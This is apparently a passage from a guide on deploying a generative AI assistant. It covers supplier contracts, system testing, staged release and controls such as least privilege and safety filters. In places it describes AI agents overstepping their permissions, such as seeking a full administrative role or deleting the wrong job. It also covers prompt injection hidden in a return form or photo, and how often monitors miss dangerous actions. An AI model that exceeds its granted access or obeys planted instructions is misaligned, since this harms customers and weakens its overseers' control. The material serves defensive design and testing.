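A supplier fails the check if it cannot say which model its product contains, no matter how good its demonstration was. If the model has been trained further, the original developer's results may no longer apply, and action MG-3.1-001 includes measuring the risks again.

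The Profile also mentions SSAE reports, in which an independent accountant follows a US attestation standard to examine a supplier's internal controls, such as limits on who can open customers' files. These reports are useful evidence about security, but they don't show whether the assistant reads a returns policy correctly. To check that, the retailer should run a trial on its own past conversations, after removing the customers' details.

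Checks on suppliers need to continue after the contract is signed. The OCC groups third-party risk with testing and internal audit in the assurance part of its framework, which covers whether controls continue to work.

### Contract terms and limits on data

Action GV-6.1-004 calls for contracts and service level agreements that cover content ownership, usage rights, quality and security. A service level agreement is a supplier's promise about measurable performance, such as the percentage of time the service will be available. Availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, while 99% allows more than seven hours.

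The remedy for a broken service promise matters as much as the percentage promised. Suppose the retailer pays $4,000 a month and gets a tenth of it back when the supplier breaks its promise. A two-day failure in December would cost the retailer $200,000, by the estimate in its risk register, and the supplier would owe it $400. The agreement gives the supplier some reason to be careful, but the retailer still bears almost the entire loss.

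Similarly, a customer who is given a wrong answer, as Jake Moffatt was, can claim against the retailer regardless of what its suppliers have promised. The supplier contract only determines whether the retailer can recover some of the money afterwards. In GV-6.2-007, NIST advises organisations to look for a clear assignment of liability, ask for notice of serious incidents, and avoid arbitrary termination of critical services. In GV-6.1-006, it recommends a right to evaluate the supplier's processes. A large developer is unlikely to grant a furniture retailer that right, so an independent auditor's report may be the realistic substitute.

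NIST also warns about terms that allow secondary use of data. The retailer sends customers' messages to the supplier to get answers, and the supplier might then use them to train its next model. The contract should let the supplier use the messages only to produce answers, name every other company that receives them, and set a date for deleting them. The retailer should review these limits when anything important changes. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC framework, a bank may revisit its privacy assessment when the model, the provider, the data or the purpose changes.

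The retailer has no practical way to check that a supplier has deleted a message, so it is safer not to send customers' personal details. The assistant can decide most refund claims without a customer's name, telephone number or card details, and software can remove these before the message goes to the supplier.

### A list of components and versions

Appendix A.1.3 suggests asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the packages inside a product. Like the inventory, it lets a buyer quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it, but at the level of single packages. For a generative AI system, the list also needs to include the model, the data and the plugins:

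| Component | Supplier | Version in use | Who decides when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | Model developer | August | Developer, after giving notice |
| Developer's own filter | Model developer | Not disclosed | Developer |
| Policy search software | Open-source project | 4.2 | Retailer |
| Returns policy | Retailer's legal team | 3 November | Retailer |
| Translation plugin | Small software firm | Not disclosed | The firm |

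When the assistant starts promising 60 days, the engineers can compare this list with the one from the last good day. They can quickly test or rule out the search software and the policy. The filter and the plugin are harder to check, because their suppliers can change them without the retailer knowing. The retailer could replace the plugin with one that has numbered versions, or at least save a set of translations every week and look for differences.

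Engineers also need to know what each supplier did to the model. Action MG-3.2-002 recommends documenting how a pre-trained model has been adapted, and notes that access to the original version helps with debugging. If only the adapted version answers incorrectly, the adaptation is the likely cause of the error.

### Notice of model changes and retesting

Some developers let a buyer choose between a fixed version of a model and a label such as "latest", which always points to the newest version. With "latest", the assistant may behave differently from one day to the next even though nobody at the retailer has changed it. A fixed version avoids this until the developer withdraws it, so the contract should specify how much notice the retailer will get.

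Three months' notice is a reasonable request for an ordinary change. A long notice period is a mistake when the old version has a dangerous flaw, because every customer would stay exposed until the period ended. The contract can allow the developer to make urgent security fixes immediately, provided that it explains the change the same day.

The retailer can use the notice period to run both versions on the same conversations. Suppose it has saved 500, with the right outcome for each. The old version gets 490 right and the new one 492, so the new one appears slightly better. But the two versions make different mistakes:

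| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 484 | 6 |
| **Old version wrong** | 8 | 2 |

If three of the six new errors are wrong refunds, that is 0.6% of the conversations, twice the rate the retailer's directors allow, and an average would not show it. Three errors are too few to establish the true rate, but they are a good reason to test more before switching.

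NIST also recommends reassessing a third-party model when a deployer uses it for a purpose that nobody initially evaluated (MG-3.1-003). The retailer should make the same comparison after its own changes, such as new instructions or a new data source.

### A plan for withdrawal or failure

A supplier can go bankrupt, raise its price tenfold or suffer a fire. The Profile suggests regular rehearsals (GV-6.2-003) and a fallback, which it says may include manual processing (GV-6.2-006).

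The retailer no longer employs enough people to process all of the assistant's conversations manually. The assistant handles about 3,300 a day, so if an employee can handle 60, the retailer would need about 55 people. But if only 400 of the conversations are refund claims, seven people can handle those while the website shows everyone else the returns policy. The retailer has to decide on this plan in advance, train the seven people, and try it on an ordinary weekday.

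A second model can take over more of the work, but it needs its own tests because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. If the retailer holds a copy of an openly released model, no supplier can withdraw that copy, but the retailer has to run the model and fix its security problems.

The plan also needs a way to cut off a supplier or tool quickly. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that, by the company's account, involved its own compromised AI tooling, fake job interviews and malicious downloads. Greig (2026) reported in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to devise special procedures during the attack to revoke access and authorisations. A retailer can write those procedures before an attack. It should list every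 key and password that each supplier holds, and name the person who can cancel them.

### The Vercel breach

These checks all begin when someone decides to buy something. In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed that an attacker had reached its internal systems through an AI tool used by one employee (Vercel, 2026).

Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) gives the supplier's account of a workspace, released in June 2025, in which AI agents could make presentations and spreadsheets and act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions.

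In March 2026, Context AI found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired investigators, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the product. But the intruder had probably already stolen OAuth tokens, which let one service use a person's account on another without a password. The attacker used this access to take over a Vercel employee's Google account and read settings that some Vercel customers had stored with the company. Such settings can include database passwords, so Vercel told the affected customers to replace them. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

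Neither company's account mentions a model giving a wrong answer, so a better benchmark score would not have helped. Vercel's purchasing checks would not have helped either, because Vercel had bought nothing. About a month after stopping the intrusion, Context AI learned, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the tokens had probably been stolen. A contract could have required Context AI to warn Vercel in March, but only if Context AI had known whom to warn.

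Context AI adds that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant such broad access. The company has an interest in sharing the blame, but the point is useful to other organisations. Action GV-6.1-007 recommends an inventory of all third parties with access to an organisation's content, along with a list of approved services. The retailer should build that inventory from the applications connected to its employees' accounts, because free tools will not appear on its invoices. It can then block new connections until someone approves them.

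### Dependence on shared models and tools

One supplier's failure can affect many organisations at once. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, and used them to take data from companies' Salesforce accounts. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Models are even more concentrated. NIST observes that organisations reuse a limited number of them because they are so difficult to train. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to consider whether errors that occur together in many high-stakes uses could have severe or even catastrophic effects.

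Shared errors are more likely than unrelated ones to affect the same customer repeatedly. Suppose three shops each wrongly refuse 2% of valid claims. If their errors are unrelated, a customer with a valid claim at each shop has an 8 in a million chance of being refused by all three (0.02³). If all three use the same model, and it always misreads the way certain customers write, 20,000 customers in a million could be refused by all three. Each shop's error rate would still be 2%, so none of them would notice anything unusual.

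Sharing a model also has benefits. When the developer corrects a flaw, every deployer can get the correction, and a popular model has more people looking for its faults. A retailer that switches to a worse model for the sake of variety may harm more of its customers. Adding a second supplier as a standby is easier to justify, as long as the two don't fail together. For example, a retailer might expect supplier failures to cost it $50,000 a year, nearly all of which an independent standby would remove. If half of that cost comes from failures at a data centre that both suppliers use, about $25,000 a year would remain. The component list should therefore record which model and which cloud company each supplier uses.

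No single deployer can measure how far a whole industry depends on one model. Regulators are better placed to measure this if organisations report which models they use. Morrison Foerster lists concentrations among the topics a bank's internal AI reports may cover.

### Small buyers

The six-employee furniture shop cannot negotiate most of this. A large developer offers it standard terms to accept or decline. If the shop asks about training data, it will probably get a link to a web page.

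Small banks have a comparable problem with technology suppliers, and US regulators have begun to ask about it. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* reports that the OCC sought comments on community banks' experiences with vendors, including the core service providers that run their basic banking software. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) also list proposed guidance on third-party risk management, issued for comment on 11 September. The federal model risk guidance from April discusses how to validate vendors' products, according to the OCC, but does not cover generative chatbots that small banks rent.

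A small shop still has some choices. It can buy from a software firm that serves hundreds of shops and has more bargaining power with the developer, though this adds another company to the supply chain. A trade association could send one list of questions on behalf of all its members and share the answers. The shop can also read the standard terms before signing, especially those on data use and termination, and pay monthly so that it can leave.

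A business that can't get an answer from a supplier should limit what the system does. For example, if a shop's supplier won't say how long it keeps messages, the shop can disconnect the order database, let the assistant answer only general questions about returns, and handle refund requests by phone.

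## Testing the whole system in conditions of use

The retailer has chosen a model, listed the system's components and worked out requirements from its hazard analysis, but nobody has yet tried the parts together with a customer. In a system test, the testers keep the whole system in place, including the written instructions, the returns policy, the payment software, the filters and the employees who take over difficult conversations. As well as checking the assistant's answers, they record whether customers got the money they were owed, how long it took and how many gave up.

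Suppose the assistant correctly accepts a claim for a torn sofa cover and asks for a photograph. The upload button does not work on older phones, so the customer leaves. Someone scoring the transcript would find nothing wrong with it.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

Much work on system testing starts from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023), which divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a model or system produces when testers examine it on its own. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy and society.

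The same fault can look different at each layer. Suppose the assistant misreads "Tuesday week", which some customers use to mean a week after the coming Tuesday. A capability test measures how often the assistant gets the date wrong. A study of people using it might find that most customers notice the error, or that they assume they have missed the deadline and give up. At the systemic layer, a researcher would ask whether other shops that rent the same model turn away the same people. The retailer can study the first two layers itself, but for the third it would need other companies' data.

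Later work has tried to turn these ideas into measurements. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) point to a framework by Wallach and colleagues (2024) that borrows from social science. It moves from a broad concept to a definition precise enough to measure, then to an instrument such as a questionnaire, and finally to individual observations. A retailer that goes from "fair treatment" to a satisfaction survey without first defining the term may measure only whether its assistant is polite.

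### Participatory engagement

Appendix A.1.5 of the Profile covers participatory engagement, field testing and red-teaming. NIST advises organisations to get participants' informed consent and pay them, as in other research with human subjects.

Participatory engagement is the least formal of these methods, and organisations mostly use it early in development. It includes focus groups, small user studies and anonymous surveys. Participants can be users, selected experts, civil society groups or people from communities that the system affects. They share their opinions, needs and objections. A focus group at the retailer might include someone who handles returns for an elderly parent. They would point out that the orders aren't in their name, so the assistant will turn them away. This problem is easy to fix while the assistant is still being designed.

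A session with a dozen people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Participants may also be wrong about their own behaviour. Someone who says they would always check a refusal against the returns policy may not bother late at night. A session on a Wednesday afternoon is also unlikely to attract the customers who find the website hardest to use.

### Field testing

In a field test, people use the system in structured settings that simulate its deployment. NIST counts usability studies and randomised experiments as field tests, and wants testers to find out how people interpret the output and what they do next.

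The retailer could recruit 400 recent customers and give each of them an order and a problem, such as a table that arrived with a broken leg. It would then randomly assign half to the assistant and half to the employees who handle claims now. Because the testers know the right outcome of every claim, they can spot customers who were wrongly refused but believed the refusal was correct. Those customers would never complain, so the mistake would not appear in the retailer's ordinary records.

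Employees also get claims wrong, so the test needs the second group. Suppose 94% of the employees' customers reach the right outcome and 88% of the assistant's customers do. The difference is six percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly six. The retailer would have fairly good evidence that the assistant is worse, but little idea of how much worse.

Small field tests are likely to miss rare problems. With 20 participants, the chance of seeing a problem that affects one customer in 100 is only 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). NIST says tests with large groups can provide estimates of how likely a harm is. Even in large tests, though, the participants aren't waiting for their own money, and they rarely include thieves.

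### Red-teaming the application

A red team can attack more parts of the system when it has the finished application than when it has only the model. It can hide an instruction to the assistant in the "reason for return" box or in a photograph of a receipt. It can also get the assistant to send the claim to a busy employee with a misleading summary, and see whether the employee waives the return scan.

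Besides teams of specialists and ordinary users, NIST describes exercises in which specialists check or modify attacks written by members of the public. People can also work with a generative model that produces attacks, which can cost less than using people alone. NIST adds that people and models may be better at provoking different kinds of harm, so the retailer shouldn't expect the cheaper exercises to replace those run by people alone.

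The testers should record how many attempts each attack took, what it achieved and whether anyone at the retailer noticed. They also need to look at the steps the assistant took because, as Srivastava points out, an agent can exceed its authority on the way to a correct final response. For example, the assistant might rightly refuse a claim after opening four other customers' orders to compare them.

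The retailer can't tell from a red-teaming success rate how often customers will encounter the same failure, because the testers were trying to cause it. Field tests are better for estimating that frequency. In its plans for a programme that combines red-teaming with field testing, NIST expected the field tests to show what content people were actually exposed to, how often it helped or harmed them, and who was affected.

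### Staged release

A deployer can learn still more by releasing the system to a few real users at a time. This is a test only if the deployer decides beforehand what would lead it to expand or withdraw access.

The retailer's directors will accept wrong refunds in up to 0.3% of conversations, and the engineers expect 0.2%. At 5% of traffic, the assistant handles 5,000 conversations in a month. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the retailer can allow at most eight wrong refunds. An assistant that performs exactly as expected would make about ten on average, so it would pass only a third of the time. At 20% of traffic, the retailer can allow 47 wrong refunds in 20,000 conversations, and the same assistant would pass about 88% of the time. Even if the true rate were 1%, wrong refunds would cost $10,000 that month, which is within the directors' limit of $15,000.

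| Stage | Who gets the assistant | Widen access if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nobody; it decides claims, but employees' decisions count | Employees can explain every disagreement | It requests another customer's order |
| Small | 5% of customers, chosen at random | There are no new kinds of failure in a month | 15 wrong refunds, or any disclosure |
| Medium | 20%, chosen at random | There are at most 47 wrong refunds in a month | 60 wrong refunds, or any disclosure |
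| Full | Everyone | | The ordinary plan to stop applies |

If the medium stage ends with 52 wrong refunds, the retailer can continue for another month, but it should add the results of the two months together. If it restarted the count each month, a bad assistant would eventually pass by chance. Employees also have to review every refund claim afterwards, about 2,400 a month at this stage, and count wrong refusals separately because these don't show up as losses.

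A small release limits how many people a failure can harm, but the failure may harm each of them just as badly. Srivastava therefore does not consider it enough to limit the release to a percentage of users when a serious harm is possible and the evidence is incomplete. The deployer also needs a control outside the model that stops that harm from reaching people. Good results in October are also weak evidence of how the assistant will perform in January, when customers return their Christmas presents, and a trick for exploiting it may not spread until enough people have the assistant to make the trick worth sharing.

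### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried model testing, red-teaming and field testing together in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals, or plan travel.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. According to NIST (2025), a plot twist represented information a system should keep private, and a meal that ignored someone's diet represented failures of personalisation such as harmful bias. The travel task dealt with confident falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. An application could also break the rules by withholding information it was allowed to give.

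NIST tested the models with short scripts: three questions about *Friends*, eight about a Fourth of July barbecue and five about a trip to Baltimore. Greenberg and colleagues report 51 red-teamers, who tried to make the applications break their rules, and 19 field testers, who used them for their own plans and interests. Both groups filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators assessed the conversations.

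The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher numbers mean a greater risk that the application is not valid or reliable. They then combined them in a "measurement tree", in which each score summarises the scores below it, so that a reader can trace a bad result to particular answers. They published three examples:

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
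|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns can't be compared with each other because the applications and tasks differ, but the results within each column vary with the type of testing. The television guide did best in model testing and worst in field testing, while the meal planner did the opposite. To explain the meal planner's results, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the model may perform poorly on scripted questions, or the script may not resemble what people really ask.

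The field testing scores alone give some support to the first explanation. Annotators rated the meal planner's risk at 3.56, while users rated it at 2.03. The annotators gave it one of their worst marks for out-of-date information, which a person planning dinner could easily overlook. For the television guide, users rated the risk higher than annotators did (5.00 against 3.58). A deployer that relied only on users or only on expert reviewers would have misjudged one of these applications.

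These results rest on little data. The meal planner's overall score comes from a small set of scripted conversations, and averaging the three kinds of test would have lowered it from 6.30 to 4.16. The scores have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues don't use them to rank models. The testers also reported how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they did or whether it made them ill.

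The annotators had trouble agreeing on what counted as a violation. They marked 111 of 964 early judgments "unable to determine". In a later, calibrated set of 267, they found violations in 49, or 18%. That figure appears to include deliberate attacks, so it does not show how often violations occur in ordinary use.

NIST's early plans included field tests with several thousand people. In June 2026, the programme's web page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from the pilot. NIST may never have published some of the work. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, also part of ARIA, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST had not published the results when the article appeared.

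### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began matching organisations that deploy generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. It required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* covers 17 applications and 16 testers, with uses including medical summaries, anti-money-laundering work and an airport chatbot. Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users.

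The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most built test data for the specific application, and many added red-teaming or simulated users to cover unusual cases. Running the tests was easier than deciding which ones mattered and what the results meant.

People and language models did most of the scoring. The Foundation considers human review alone too slow at scale, but wants people to calibrate any model used as a judge. The retailer could have employees score 200 conversations and compare their scores with the judge's. If the judge misses half the wrong refunds, the retailer can't rely on a low error count from it. The Foundation recommends checking intermediate steps as well as final outputs, and considers this necessary for agents.

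Some testers knew very little about the systems they tested. The AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) describes a road-safety chatbot whose tester didn't know which model it used or what extra safeguards the deployer had added. Testers without this information can still find failures, as an attacker would, but they can't easily tell which component caused them.

The pilot led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The pilot also helped shape IMDA's voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest 13 case studies cover applications including a chatbot that gives clinical guidance to junior doctors and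 another that offers emotional support to children. Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms.

These programmes show that outside testing of working systems is feasible in many industries, but they provide much less evidence about how safe the systems are. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester, so the public can learn how a hospital's chatbot was tested but not how often it was wrong.

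### Weighing failures by consequence in R-BED

Even when a deployer has all the results, it still has to decide what to do about them. Srivastava's R-BED, published in November 2026, is a method for making that decision. For harm that follows from a failure, it breaks the expected loss into parts:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

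At the retailer, something goes wrong in 2% of conversations, a tenth of those end in a wrong refund, and the average wrong refund is $50 once the limit is in place. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $50, or 10 cents a conversation. Each of these three numbers needs its own evidence. A benchmark may help estimate how often something goes wrong, but to estimate how often that leads to a wrong refund, testers have to cause failures on purpose and see whether the safeguards catch them.

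R-BED applies stricter rules to severe or irreversible harms rather than combining all harms into one weighted score. The team that built the system can't be the only source of evidence about these harms, and any safeguard the deployer relies on must have been measured under challenge. The deployer can't fully release the system while a claim about such a harm is "unresolved" because the evidence is inadequate. For claims about rates, the deployer must set the acceptable limit before the test, and the upper end of the confidence interval must not exceed that limit.

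If testers check the retailer's ban on revealing customers' details in 2,995 conversations and find no disclosures, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. At 100,000 conversations a month, that could still mean nearly 100 disclosures. The retailer should instead directly test a barrier outside the model, such as order software that returns only the logged-in customer's records.

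Srivastava applies R-BED to an invented refund agent and supplies a script that reproduces the numbers. The example shows that the method can be applied consistently and can expose a weak safeguard that a high task-success rate would hide. But R-BED has not yet been validated empirically, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test. A system with a complete record can also still be unsafe if the tests behind that record were poor.

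### Cost, repeatability and when a model test is enough

Field tests are slow and expensive, and developers can reasonably object that a model may be out of date before the results arrive. The Oxford experiment with medical chatbots took about three months just to collect its responses. Repeating a test may also produce a different result because the model or the participants have changed. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the Singapore pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result.

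A deployer can reduce these drawbacks while still testing with real users. It can save the conversations from one field test, with the participants' permission, and replay the opening messages whenever the model changes. It can also fix the model version during the test and publish the tasks and scoring rules so that others can repeat it. Replayed messages can't show how a person would react to a new answer, so the deployer still needs new participants when it gives the assistant a new power or switches it to a very different model.

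For some decisions, a model-level test is enough. If a model can't add up the prices on an order, the retailer can reject it without recruiting anyone to test it. A model-level test may also be enough for a low-risk tool, such as the one that drafts product descriptions for an employee to edit.

Testing in conditions of use is also the right way to find out whether a model gives consistent answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes running the same request many times, then changing one detail and comparing the spread of answers. Suppose a model approves a claim in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 75 of 100 when the customer mentions that English is their second language. The "total variation distance" between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the differences in how often each answer appears, or ½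 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

The retailer should investigate a shift like that before any customer uses the assistant. Repeated runs cost far less than a field test and don't require anyone to be wrongly refused. Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution that rare answers may never appear in the sample and that the results apply only to the model, wording and settings tested. The runs also cover only the details a deployer thinks to change, and customers will mention others.

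## Controls around the model: access limits, filters and human oversight

Some failures will appear only with real customers, however carefully the retailer tests its assistant. Controls around the model can stop some of these failures and limit the damage from the rest. Developers of the most capable models also rely on such controls. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

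### One request from login to reply

A customer opens the chat one evening, attaches a photograph and writes, "One of the lamps came cracked. I'd like my $45 back."

The first control limits who can ask the assistant for what. Anyone can ask about the returns policy, but customers have to sign in before the assistant opens an order. The retailer also limits each account to 30 messages an hour so that nobody can use a script to run up the retailer's bill with the model's developer.

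Input checks come next. Some are simple rules, such as blanking out anything that looks like a card number. Others are models trained to recognise abuse or text that looks like an instruction to the assistant. NIST covers both kinds in action MG-3.2-005, and asks organisations in GV-3.2-003 to define which queries an application should refuse. A retailer that doesn't define these leaves the decision to the filter's maker. A general filter for violent content might block a customer who writes that a shelf fell and "there was blood everywhere", even though that customer urgently needs to reach an employee.

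The assistant then looks up the order and the current returns policy, which are its only approved sources. This keeps out old forum posts, but the model can still misread the right document. The retailer can catch some of these errors by making the assistant quote a sentence from the policy for every deadline it gives. Ordinary software can then check that the sentence appears in the policy and that the number of days in it matches the assistant's answer.

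This customer bought two lamps, one for $45 and one for $60. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic's account of an automatic check on its programming agent, describes a user who told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. To prevent a similar guess about which lamp the customer means, the retailer shows the customer the item, the amount and the card and asks for confirmation before it pays the refund. An employee also has to approve any refund over $50.

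The payment software also has a daily limit. If the assistant pays about $10,000 in refunds on a normal day and the software stops it at $15,000, no trick can cost more than $15,000 in a day. In January, honest refunds would exceed that limit and be held up, so employees need to be ready to take over.

Before the reply goes out, an output check scans it for other people's details and for promises the assistant is not allowed to make. The retailer also labels the reply as AI-written and records which versions of the model and the policy produced it.

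Labels matter for the photograph too, because an image generator can easily produce a picture of a cracked lamp. Some generators add a watermark or attach provenance data, but a missing label is weak evidence that an image is real, since many generators add neither and ordinary copying can remove attached data. NIST therefore advises organisations to measure the rates of false positives and false negatives in their methods for checking a file's origin (MS-2.7-005).

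Suppose customers send 10,000 photographs a month and 100 are fakes. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would flag 90 fakes and 99 genuine ones. More than half of the flagged customers would be honest. The retailer can reasonably ask flagged customers to send back the lamp, but it shouldn't refuse their claims because of the flag alone.

### Least privilege

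Several of these controls apply the principle of least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes as giving a person or program only the access it needs for its stated function. According to the paper, agents often break this rule because they typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task requires them. An engineer can work out what access a conventional program needs from what it does, but this is harder for a model, which can do an enormous range of things.

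Giving an agent only the permissions it needs, known as least privilege, limits the harm from an error whatever caused it. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may go further than the user wanted in trying to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions planted in a file, or pursue a goal of its own. A filter or a human reviewer has to recognise the danger in each case, but an agent without permission to delete customer records can't delete them for any of these reasons.

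The retailer's order software, for example, returns only the signed-in customer's records, so an assistant that makes a mistake or is hijacked can't expose other customers' orders. The payment tool doesn't accept card numbers, so a refund can go only to the card that paid for the lamp.

Permissions can also change during a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends tying them to the agent's role and the current step. While the assistant examines the photograph, it has no payment tool, so an instruction hidden in the picture cannot start a payment at that point. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that an agent should get authority only when it needs it, and only by an explicit grant. When the customer confirms, the retailer's software could let the assistant refund $45 on that order, then withdraw the permission ten minutes later.

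An organisation can also instruct or train the model to use less powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. It considers written instructions to prefer the weakest adequate tool, and training that makes stronger tools a last resort. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's agent was asked for read-only access to billing data and tried to obtain a role with full administrative control, but was stopped by an automatic check. Instructions and training are worth having, but they work only if the model follows them, while the database enforces its permissions whatever the model does.

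Permission checks can be fast. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measured a median delay of 67.6 milliseconds per tool call when the check ran on a laptop. Most of that time went on starting the checking program and passing messages to it. If the assistant makes six calls to settle a claim, the customer waits about 0.4 seconds longer.

The larger burden is setting permissions and updating them whenever the assistant is used for a new task. People get tired of this and grant too much access. Anthropic found that 62% of users of its programming agent had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

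Least privilege also cannot prevent errors within the agent's permissions. The assistant has to be able to refund $45, so it can refund $45 to the wrong customer. It can also be rude, or deny a refund to someone who is owed one. Catching those errors requires a filter or a person to check the content.

### What filters wrongly block and what they cost

A typical filter model scores each message, and the deployer chooses the score at which to block it. A stricter setting catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 such models and found that this trade-off varied widely among them. Some, including the ShieldGemma series, wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

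Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures from a working service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the company's filter, which is trained on examples generated from written rules, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Both versions target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *PGuard* (2026) reports on a group of filters for harmful content more generally.

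| Filter | Share of traffic blocked | Blocked per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38% of production traffic | 380 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% of production traffic | 50 |
| PGuard filters | 3.7–5.1% of harmless text messages | 3,700–5,100 |

Part of the gap comes from what each filter is designed to detect, since a weapons filter is unlikely to block an ordinary question. The higher rates also compound over a conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 4% of messages and a customer sends five, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 18% (1 − 0.96⁵), assuming the errors are independent.

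A filter's average error rate can also hide which users are most affected. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its classifier wrongly blocked 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of graduate-level ones. At those rates, a secondary school might never notice the filter, while a university chemistry department would lose about a quarter of its graduate-level questions. Larger versions of the classifier generally made fewer of these mistakes.

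The successor also needs much less computing. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, cites developers' figures of 23.7% extra computing for the first version and roughly 1% for the new one. Much of the saving comes from running a simpler check first. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, this check used a third as much computing as the accurate one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The average computing used was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of what running the accurate check on everything would take. A later design saved far more by reusing calculations that the main model had already made.

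The design that uses less compute did not obviously weaken the protection. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But as *Exstill* points out, the more accurate check is never applied to anything the first check lets through. OpenAI sometimes runs its more careful check in the background to avoid delays, so the user may read the answer before the check finishes.

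Filters can hinder a system much more in other settings. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested them on agents that control robots. One agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a filter, but only 45.2% with a filter that wrongly flagged 26.8% of them. The slowest filter made the agent take about 20 times as long.

Anthropic reports that the fast first stage of the check on its programming agent wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After a slower second stage reviewed the flagged actions, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% figure is based on just 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The besthub.dev article *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in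 which the check missed 81% of risky actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of safe ones.

Even at Anthropic's rates, most blocks may be mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the check stops about eight of them and blocks 40 harmless ones. Anthropic makes these mistakes less disruptive by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. The retailer could similarly pass a blocked message to an employee instead of ending the chat.

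### The arithmetic of layers

If no single check is good enough, the retailer can use several. Suppose it has three checks against false claims, and each misses 10% of them. If the checks' mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the false claims, or one in 1,000.

But some claims may fool every check. Imagine that 50 of the 1,000 come with a plausible story and a genuine photograph of somebody else's broken lamp. Each check still misses 100 claims: these 50, and 50 of the other 950. Even if the checks' mistakes on the other 950 are unrelated, the total that gets past all three is

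50 + 950 × (50/950)³ ≈ 50.1

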